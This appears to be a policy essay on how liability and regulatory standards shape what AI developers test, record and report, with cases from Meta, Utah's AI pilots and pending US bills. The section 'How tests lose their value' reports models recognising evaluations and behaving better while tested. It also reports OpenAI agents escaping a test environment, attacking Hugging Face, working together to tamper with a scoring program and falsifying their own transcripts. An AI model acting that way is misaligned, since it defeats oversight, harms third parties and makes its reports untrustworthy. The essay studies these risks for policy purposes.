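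To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The last two are measured results, but they are fairly weak evidence. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%. If physicians would disagree with a system 8% of the time, it still has nearly a one-in-five chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. Agreement is also a surrogate endpoint, because a physician can approve a cream that fails to clear the patient's skin.

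The last stage could let a fault persist for some time. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a month and two of them are wrong. If no patient reports a problem, a 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one error in the first month, and only a 72% chance over six months. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, since serious harm is rare and patients can see whether their skin is getting worse, but it would be a poor way to supervise a system that prescribed heart drugs.

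Liability stays in place during the pilot. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state doesn't endorse the system, and Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the outputs. Physically harmed patients keep any legal remedies the agreement doesn't expressly waive. But the usual rule that a drug company warns the doctor rather than the patient makes less sense if no doctor sees the prescription before the patient does. Courts have sometimes required drug companies to warn patients directly in mass vaccination programmes for this reason, and might do so here.

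The state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA permission.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it can be to agree on when evidence is good enough. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter that, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state let it continue. After about three months, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but a practitioner was still authorising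 every renewal. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of it for later. The maker of a new drug would have to supply that evidence before selling it, though the medicines Doctronic renews have already met that requirement.

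## What each standard leads developers to test, record and leave unexamined

A drug company runs trials because it can't sell the drug without them. Most AI developers face no such rule, so what they learn about their products depends partly on how much that knowledge could cost them in court. The table shows what a developer would do under each standard if it cared only about its legal costs. Developers also care about their reputations, and many of their staff care about users, so the table describes pressures and doesn't predict what any company will do.

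| Judged by | Test before release | Measure after release | Log | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Little | Little | Policies that state a good purpose | Written warnings, and studies with alarming answers |
| Defect | The design against safer versions | How the design compares with rivals' | Reasons for rejecting each safer version | Building a safer version it doesn't plan to sell |
| Care | Whatever competent developers test | Complaints, and the response to them | Tests, meetings and decisions | Warnings that nobody follows up |
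| Strict liability | Anything that could cause a costly injury | Injuries it can still prevent | Evidence of other causes | Users who could cost more than they pay |
| Rate of harm | Changes in harm between trial groups | Harm among users and a comparison group | Use and outcomes | High-risk users, and thorough counting if it does the counting itself |

Suppose a company is about to give its companion chatbot long-term memory, so that it can mention things a user told it months ago. Some staff worry that lonely teenagers will come to depend on the chatbot.

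If a company is responsible only for what it intended or knew, it has reason to record its good intentions and ask few questions. It has little reason to study dependence, because a reassuring result would add little to its defence and an alarming one could support punitive damages. It may also benefit from keeping bad news from senior managers. Bell's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (2026) reports how the head of Instagram, testifying in August, responded to the claim that employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety.

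If the company is liable for defects, it should compare the memory with safer versions, such as one that forgets everything after 30 days, and record why it rejected them. But testing a safer version can give a plaintiff evidence of a reasonable alternative design and what it would cost. In 2020, Meta tested hiding like counts on Instagram after research had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, the states suing Meta presented evidence that the company expected the change to cost 1% of its advertising revenue and then declined to make it the default. Meta has long said that the results were inconclusive. If a developer never builds the 30-day memory, the plaintiff's expert has to argue from a hypothetical product.

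Under a standard of reasonable care, the company should run the tests that other competent developers run, respond to staff warnings and keep minutes of the decision. It has less reason to invent a new test for dependence, though a jury could still decide that the whole industry should have had one. It also has reason to add safeguards that look responsible, such as an optional reminder to take a break, but little reason to check whether anyone uses them. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' wellbeing at Instagram, testified that only 0.165% of them turned on such a reminder. By his account, cited in Platformer, his manager told him not to worry about this because the team existed partly to protect the company against lawsuits.

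Strict liability makes the minutes much less useful. The company has reason to look for any way the memory could cause an expensive injury, including those no court would expect it to check. It also has reason to keep transcripts that might point to another cause, such as one in which a user described a suicide plan before the company switched the memory on. But the easiest way to reduce what it pays may be to close the account of anyone who mentions suicide. Some of those people would be safer without the chatbot, but others would lose something that was helping them, and the company wouldn't have to pay for that loss.

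If a regulator judges the company by its rate of harm, the company should give the memory to half its users first and compare the two groups. But the company could also lower its rate by turning away high-risk users. A 2003 study by the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that when New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. A regulator can reduce the problem by adjusting for each user's initial risk.

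A company that counts its own cases of harm also benefits from missing some. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* describes a 2021 email in which Mark Zuckerberg complained that Meta faced more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material. He wrote that reporting it "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms".

### The incentive not to know

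Suppose there is a 30% chance that the chatbot's memory will do $300 million of harm, and otherwise it will do none. A $5 million study would show whether it will, and a fix would cost $200 million. If the company runs the study and finds the danger, it will pay for the fix, because the harm would cost it more. Studying therefore costs $65 million on average, which is $5 million for the study plus 30% of the $200 million fix.

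| The company pays for | Average cost of not studying | Average cost of studying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harm it knew about | $0 | $65 million |
| All the harm | $90 million | $65 million |
| Harm it knew about or should have discovered | $90 million | $65 million |

Under the first rule, the company saves $65 million by staying ignorant, while its users suffer $90 million of harm on average. If it has to pay for all the harm, studying costs it $25 million less than not studying.

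Economic analysis of this problem goes back to Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his results. Strict liability gives a company the right incentive both to learn about a risk and to act on what it learns. Whether a negligence rule does the same depends on its details, such as whether courts judge the company's decision to stay uninformed or only the care it took afterwards.

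The third row of the table shows what happens when courts also judge the decision whether to run the study. By Hand's formula, the company should run it, because it costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of replacing $300 million of harm with a $200 million fix, an average saving of $30 million. If a company that skips the study has to pay for any harm the study would have uncovered, skipping it costs $90 million on average, so the company will want to run it.

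The duty has this effect only if it is enforced fairly reliably. Victims would need to prove that a reasonable company would have run the study and that the study would have revealed the danger. If their chance of proving both is below 72%, the company still saves money by not running the study. A regulator could instead fine the company for skipping the study, whether or not anyone was hurt. But if the company otherwise paid only for harm it knew about, the fine would have to exceed $65 million, which is 13 times the price of the study, because the company skips the study mainly to avoid paying for the fix.

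Strict liability has a similar weakness, which matters a great deal for chatbots. The $90 million figure depends on victims being able to prove what harmed them. If they could prove only a fifth of the harm without the company's study, the company would pay $18 million if it skipped the study, which might be exactly the evidence the other victims needed. Even strict liability can therefore reward a company for not studying injuries with many possible causes, such as self-harm.

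Insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. A company that runs the study has a 70% chance of paying $5 million and a 30% chance of paying $205 million. A company that doesn't could insure itself against all the harm for a fair premium of about $90 million. That is more than the average cost of studying, but a company that couldn't survive a $205 million bill might prefer it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken the incentive to learn for this reason, under both strict liability and negligence. They add that insurers usually renew policies every year and can raise the premium after a bad year, so some incentive to learn remains. An insurer could also refuse to cover the memory until the company had run the study.

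Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe the opposite worry, from Louis Kaplow and Shavell, who argued that a negligence standard can make companies spend too much on information, because a company that learns exactly what the law requires, and does it, escapes liability altogether. That may be true of legal advice, but the danger seems smaller for research into whether chatbots hurt people, since the company also has to pay to fix any problems it finds.

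### Meta's research after the 2021 leaks

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Meta research that an employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. Some of the research found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked his senior managers that month whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health. In the email, which 9to5Mac quotes, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well for Apple. Platformer writes that Meta sharply cut its internal research and data sharing after the leaks.

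Two former Meta researchers described the change in written answers to a Senate committee in September 2025. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025), who studied young people's use of Meta's virtual reality headsets, writes that company lawyers never let her do research with children under 13, even though Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10. She says they also rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including what kinds of harm children were experiencing, so she gathered evidence from public app reviews instead. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) writes that lawyers told him some studies couldn't go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. He adds that lawyers edited the results of almost every report he published after the leaks. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office states that researchers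 could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

Meta rejects this account. In the statements that Savage quotes, the company says that the researchers stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that it never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13. It says it changed its procedures after the leaks to make research more accurate and to get the findings into product decisions. It also says that its lawyers give advice but never edit results, that research leaders choose the studies, and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. When researchers accused Meta of deleting evidence from an interview in Germany about a child under 13, it replied that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. Savage answers that the child's mother had consented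 and that the researchers had collected nothing that identified the child.

The figure of 180 studies proves little, because a company could approve that many and still block the few most likely to reveal serious harm. An approved study may also never take place. Savage says Meta approved a project on checking users' ages but never carried it out. However, she and Sattizahn are critics of their former employer, and their evidence about Instagram is weaker because both worked mainly on virtual reality.

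However, some of Meta's internal documents support them. After the District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, Meta tried to keep four documents confidential because they described its lawyers' advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarises them. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. All four dated from 2022 and 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits.

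Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client used the advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025 the judge, Yvonne Williams, found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so and ordered it to hand over the documents, but she did not decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In January 2026 two California courts looked at the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion, partly because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's order in place in July, holding that she had made no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026)).

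This is good evidence that lawyers shaped what Meta studied, but weaker evidence that a particular standard of liability was responsible. Zuckerberg's email was largely about public criticism, which would have hurt Meta even if nobody could sue. Some of the behaviour also seems to predate the leaks. The Jakarta Post (2025) describes plaintiffs' claims that Meta blocked tests of safety features and shut down research into its effects on mental health. In that 2020 research, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped the work because the method was flawed.

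The link between a legal rule and a company's ignorance is clearer in the case of children's ages. Under federal privacy law, a website for the general public needs parents' permission to collect a child's data only if it has "actual knowledge" that the child is under 13. According to Platformer, the states alleged that Meta's researchers were careful not to identify such children in their studies. Sattizahn says a research director told him that Meta would probably have to remove a large number of accounts if it had better data on ages. Any attempt to avoid knowing didn't work very well, because the states also cited an internal report to Zuckerberg about four million Instagram users under 13.

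AI developers have noticed the March 2026 verdicts against Meta. Vanian (2026) wrote afterwards, in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, that researchers' work "can become a liability". Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst made a narrower argument to jurors in Tennessee, that the company shouldn't publish its user research because the leaks had shown how easily people misinterpret it.

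### How tests lose their value

A developer that does run tests may still learn less than it appears to. Once a model's test score determines whether it can be sold, the developer has a reason to raise the score by any available means, and the score becomes a worse guide to safety. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy in the 1970s.

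A developer can get a harmful model through a safety test without cheating. Suppose a model may go on sale only if it gives no harmful replies in 1,000 test conversations. A model that gives a harmful reply in one of every 500 conversations, on average, has a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains and tests 20 such versions, there is a nearly 95% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer will release that one. Its report to the regulator would be accurate, but the regulator could learn very little from it unless it also mentioned the other 19 versions.

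Training can also raise a test score without making the model safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues found this in *Teaching Claude Why* when they trained Claude models on cases like those in the test. A regulator who saw only the test would have credited Anthropic with a safety improvement that did not show up in separate audits. A court could make the same mistake by treating a passing score as proof of reasonable care.

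A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, the test will measure a rate of 0.2%. In 2015, regulators discovered a similar problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI developer can end up with the same problem without anyone intending it, so evidence that a developer tested honestly doesn't establish that its results are right.

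AI agents have even tried to interfere with how their tests are scored. Platformer reports that METR, an organisation that audits AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. METR found that agents were working together on a general way to fool or tamper with the program that scored one of their cybersecurity tests. Some had also found ways to falsify the transcripts of their own work.

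Keeping tests secret, changing them often and using outside testers all make scores harder to manipulate, although a model can recognise a secret test if the conversation looks artificial. Injury figures are harder to manipulate than test scores, but studies of chatbots have so far measured loneliness and dependence far more often than injury. The most practical check may be to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real conversations, which is possible only if somebody has kept records of those conversations.

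### Duties to keep and report records

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, though many of them haven't taken effect. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. The developer must build such a system to log events automatically, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and monitor the system after release according to a plan. It must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

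The EU AI Act doesn't usually class a general chatbot as a high-risk system. But since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

Individual incidents get reported only when somebody suspects that the system caused them. In the warm chatbot example, there was only a 13% chance that the update had caused any particular self-harm event, so a developer could review each event separately and reasonably report none of them. Only a monitoring plan that compared users with similar people who didn't have the update would be likely to reveal the increase in self-harm.

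California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about catastrophes. Developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition probably doesn't cover a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide.

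The state's law on companion chatbots comes closer to that kind of harm. From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That figure will be hard to interpret because it could rise if the chatbot gets better at detecting despair or if more users are in despair. It also won't show what happened to the users who were referred.

Once a company has reason to expect a lawsuit, US law requires it to preserve relevant evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records that nobody can restore or replace. If the company was careless, the judge may do only what is needed to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or may decide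 the case against it.

But the rule punishes developers for losing records, not for failing to create them. A developer that deletes incriminating chats after a family's lawyer writes to it risks serious penalties. One that decided two years earlier to delete all chats after a day probably doesn't, and one that never logged them certainly doesn't. *Acting with AI* would close this gap by treating missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. For AI agents, it would require tamper-evident records of the user's instructions and the agent's tool use, permissions and approvals. The EU's product liability directive takes a related approach when a defendant fails to disclose evidence.

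The proposal suits agents that spend money or send messages for their users, because without a log it may be impossible to tell whether the user approved the harmful step. The METR investigation suggests that the agent must also be unable to edit the log. But courts shouldn't presume against the developer whenever a record is missing. If a model runs entirely on the user's phone, the developer has no transcripts, and many users would regard that as a safety feature. A fair court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have kept the record, and whether it would have helped answer the question in dispute.

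### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

In May 2025 federal magistrate judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order required it to keep them, with exemptions for some business and educational customers. The duty to keep saving new chats ended in September 2025.

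Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Some had presumably told ChatGPT about illnesses, affairs or crimes because they believed they could delete the conversation. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing those details protects people whose chats mention only a name or an address, but it does less for someone who described an unusual illness, a job and a small town in the same conversation.

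How much data a developer needs to keep depends on the standard. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of a million conversations would include about 100 such answers, and the estimate would usually be within 20% of the true rate. The developer could delete all the other conversations. But a family that sues over one death needs that person's conversations, and a random sample is unlikely to contain them. Sometimes they will still be in the person's account. If not, a design or negligence claim may fail for lack of evidence, even though the regulator has a good estimate of the overall rate.

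A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small random sample of conversations for measuring rates, and to keep conversations longer when the system detects serious danger. That would preserve most of the evidence in cases like Adam Raine's, where ChatGPT had repeatedly recommended help. It would miss conversations in which the system failed to notice the danger, and those may be the worst failures. It would also give the most distressed users the least privacy, so a developer would need to tell users about the rule and restrict who could read the chats.

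### Protecting research without hiding it from victims

If companies avoid research because plaintiffs might use it, a legislature could keep that research out of court. But if a company pays only for harm that it is proved to have known about, complete protection would leave it with no financial reason to act on what it finds. In the example of the chatbot's memory, the company could run the $5 million study in secret, discover the danger and leave the memory as it was, since nobody could use the study to prove what it knew.

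The dispute over Meta's four documents concerned a narrower protection, for lawyers' advice about research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, argues that companies need to speak frankly with their lawyers to obey the law. Lawyers routinely review drafts, for example to stop one employee's speculation from looking like the company's conclusion. The two groups say that if any advice that makes a lawsuit harder to win can count as misconduct, hardly any advice is safe, and companies won't know in advance what will stay confidential.

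They prefer the distinction a Los Angeles court made in January 2026. Plaintiffs may use the research and criticise how the company directed and described it. The legal advice behind those choices stays confidential, as long as nobody destroys the research or conceals it in the lawsuit. A federal magistrate judge took a similar approach in June. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that the judge kept lawyers' advice about altering a slide deck confidential but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck.

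That line works well when a lawyer changes a report, because plaintiffs can compare the versions. But when a lawyer stops a study, there is no report to compare, and the advice may be the only evidence that the company chose not to investigate. Victims therefore have a stronger claim to see advice that blocked research than advice about how to word it. A lawyer may have an innocent reason to block a study, such as protecting children's data, so a judge should read the advice privately first, as Williams did. The Chamber and NetChoice could fairly reply that lawyers would then give such advice over the phone.

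Hospitals have a protection that might suit AI developers better. A 2005 federal law lets them send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations without having to give those analyses to plaintiffs, who can still get the patient's medical records. Similarly, a law could protect engineers' candid discussion of why a chatbot failed, while plaintiffs could still get the transcripts, the test results and the measured rates of harm. Some companies would try to label everything as analysis, as some hospitals have, and courts would have to decide what qualifies. Even so, this seems better than protecting all the research or none of it. Developers would still need a duty to investigate, because protection alone doesn't make a company pay for a study or a $200 million fix.

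Outside researchers could do some of the work that companies avoid, if they could get the data. The auditor in Meta's settlement will have access to it, but victims and the public will see only summaries. Meta also announced an independent foundation that would study teenagers' wellbeing using data from users who consent. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack report in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough to create real change* that they could find nothing in the settlement obliging Meta to fund the foundation or share data with it. If they are right, the states couldn't use the settlement to make Meta do either.

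## Rules that combine design duties with measured results

Meta's settlement binds only Meta. A legislature has to write a general rule to make every developer test its products or share its data. That rule can govern what companies build, the results they get or how they manage risk.

### Three kinds of regulation

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described three kinds of rule in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A design rule, which they call technology-based, specifies what a company must build or install. A performance rule sets a result and lets the company decide how to reach it. A management-based rule requires the company to identify its own hazards, choose controls and check that they work.

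In July 2026 Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed a design rule that would require AI developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, partly to prevent attacks like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). An inspector could check compliance by trying the switch. But a switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time, and nobody watching individual conversations would have noticed the harm done by the warm chatbot.

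Under a performance rule, a regulator might allow a driverless fleet on the road only if it has at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. US vehicle safety standards instead rely on objective, repeatable tests. Marchant points out that companies could easily design driverless cars to pass such tests, but the real danger lies in situations nobody anticipated. A rule based on the crash rate would cover those situations because they occur in actual driving, but some people would be hurt before the regulator had enough data.

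California's SB 53 is largely management-based, because developers that must publish safety plans decide for themselves what to test and how much risk is acceptable.

Coglianese and Lazer think design rules work best when companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and performance rules work best when the government can measure results cheaply. Management-based rules are for cases where neither is true. Chatbots fit that description fairly well, since they differ from one another, change often and cause harm that is hard to count.

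There is some evidence that planning rules can change what companies do, despite the risk that companies will write good plans and change nothing. Lori Bennear (2007) studied US states that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Releases fell by about 30% compared with factories elsewhere, although the effect lasted only about six years. Bennear could measure this because factories had to report their releases. Chatbot companies have no comparable duty to report injuries among their users.

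### When regulation works better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability is better if the company knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it, because liability lets the company choose its own precautions. Regulation is better if the company couldn't pay for the harm or victims probably wouldn't sue. Liability also often has lower administrative costs, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe companies too.

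| | Self-harm after using a chatbot | Biased hiring tool | Catastrophic cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer, if it investigates | The developer and employer, but a regulator could easily check their data | The developer about its model, the government perhaps about attackers and targets |
| Could the company pay? | A large one could | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue? | Some families would, but many couldn't prove causation | Rarely | Only if someone traced the attack to the model |
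| Which is cheaper to run? | Unclear | Regulation, because one analysis covers every applicant | Regulation, because few companies build such models |

The considerations conflict in the self-harm case. The developer knows more, which favours liability, but only if the developer has a reason to investigate. Lawsuits can deal with cases documented in transcripts, like Adam Raine's, but small increases in risk across millions of users probably need a regulator.

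The hiring tool is a stronger case for regulation. Suppose the tool costs 1,000 women $5,000 each by wrongly rejecting them. The total harm is $5 million, but no single applicant would spend $100,000 on a statistician to recover $5,000. They could sue together, as the older applicants in Derek Mobley's case are trying to do, but someone has to suspect the tool first. A regulator could require employers to submit their selection rates, but the federal agency responsible has moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Shavell's argument is weaker when the regulator has decided not to act.

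In the cyberattack case, the deciding factor is probably that no developer could pay for trillions of dollars of damage. The government may also have intelligence about possible attackers that the developer lacks.

### What the American proposals would change

Liability for defects under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2937*, 2025), is strict in name, but anyone who claims a design defect must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under the Third Restatement. This proof is not required if the design is "manifestly unreasonable".

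A second Senate proposal deals with AI agents that hack computers. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack anyone. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that reports of the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

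At the end of September 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced a bill to close this gap. The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers both criminal and civil liability, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

Two of the other proposals are model bills that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in July 2026 for states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability for catastrophes. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable models as products and set rules for how courts judge whether they are defective. The remaining proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a duty of care that would require chatbot companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to children, test for it and publish the results.

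| Proposal | What triggers liability | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Main defences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, poor warnings, a broken warranty or a defect | Causation and, for most design defects, a safer alternative | Someone else's modification was the only cause; the risk was obvious (warning claims) | Introduced September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
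| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an AI agent, plus fault | For developers, that they knew or should have known the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know | Announced September 2026 |
| Catastrophic harm model bill | Catastrophic harm | That an advanced model caused harm above a threshold | Harm below the threshold; no causation | No force unless a state adopts it |
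| Product liability model bill | A defect that causes harm | The defect and causation | Someone else's unforeseeable alteration caused the harm, which the developer must prove | No force unless a state adopts it |
| Chatbot duty of care | Failure to take reasonable precautions for minors | In a lawsuit, carelessness and causation | Reasonable care | No such federal law by 30 November 2026 |

Reports from 1 October 2026 differ on whether the hacking bill had been introduced. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming", while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

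Reports also differ on the hacking bill's standard. According to Roll Call, developers would be liable for reckless design. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a standard closer to negligence, with developers liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards when they had reason to know what their system could do. That standard would be sensible for compensation but harsh for prison, which Murphy has suggested executives could face. Mills also writes that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. Because a program has no state of mind, a court would have to decide whose recklessness counts.

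The AI LEAD Act would do more than the others about insolvent developers, because a claimant could recover from the deployer as though it were the developer if the developer can't pay. After Character.AI's bankruptcy, Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Under the bill, a company that put the technology into its own app might be liable for defects it didn't create, so it would have good reason to test the model first.

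Under the institute's product liability bill, courts would mostly examine how the developer worked. They would consider whether people could realistically control the model, whether the company had reasonable security and safety procedures, and how well it tested the model before release. The developer would have to keep the relevant records for six years, and if it couldn't produce them, a court could assume that they were unfavourable. Courts would also consider monitoring after release, but the bill doesn't mention comparing a model's rate of harm with its rivals' rates. A developer with excellent procedures and a poor safety record might therefore do better in court than one with poor procedures and an excellent record.

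The catastrophic harm bill is much closer to an outcome-based standard. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so the bill could cover harm from ordinary chatbots as well as single large disasters.

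Suppose 110 of the warm chatbot's 150 extra self-harm events were deaths. The company would exceed the threshold, but families would still struggle to show which deaths the update caused. The state attorney general might do better, because the bill also allows civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation. If a court accepted statistical evidence and counted each death as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $550 million.

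The threshold is hard to defend for harms like these. A developer with a billion users and 100 deaths would be strictly liable, while one with 5 million users and 90 deaths would not, although its users died at 180 times the rate. The bill also gives no credit for deaths a model prevents. A threshold makes more sense for a single cyberattack, where the number of users matters less than the size of the damage.

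The bill makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of the release. A developer could argue that this clause limits its liability for open models to foreseeable harm. That would bring back the question of whether the harm was foreseeable, which strict liability is supposed to avoid.

"Duty of care" can also mean a duty that only the government enforces. In September 2026, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could prevent states from adopting the institute's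 model bills, whereas the AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from some liability if it meets stated requirements. An early version of California's SB 813 offered one. According to Plural Policy's summary, it would have created a presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 creates what the California State Senate calls a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems.

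Marchant argues for safe harbours mainly because companies have too little reason to follow voluntary standards. Driverless car makers already have detailed safety standards, including one for dangers that arise when no component has failed. More companies would follow these standards if doing so gave them some protection in court. Marchant would also let injured people use a company's failure to follow them as evidence of carelessness. He wants the protection to be partial, which seems much easier to defend than complete immunity.

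One objection is that a standard covers only the dangers known when it was written. A certificate based on the tests in use in April 2025 could have protected OpenAI from claims about that month's GPT-4o update, because those tests missed the model's flattery of users. Private bodies can revise their standards faster than governments can, but industry members often dominate the committees and may be slow to adopt a test their own products would fail.

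A safe harbour can also remove a company's reason to watch what happens after release. Suppose the company behind the warm chatbot gets its certificate and then learns that a $20 million filter would prevent 50 of the 150 extra events, which would cause $100 million of harm. Without a safe harbour, the company would save money by installing the filter if victims could prove their losses. Complete immunity would make it cheaper to do nothing. If the certificate only made cases harder to win, installing the filter would save money as long as the company expected to pay for more than 20% of that harm.

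The early version of SB 813 only partly addressed this. Pillsbury's account of the April 2025 text describes an exception for intentional misconduct, and certifiers could withdraw certificates from systems that didn't comply. But a company that keeps selling a product after learning of a danger may be reckless without intending any harm, so the exception might not apply. Shavell's 1984 article gives a more general reason not to excuse every company that complies. A regulator writes its rules for typical companies, and some companies are more dangerous than the typical one.

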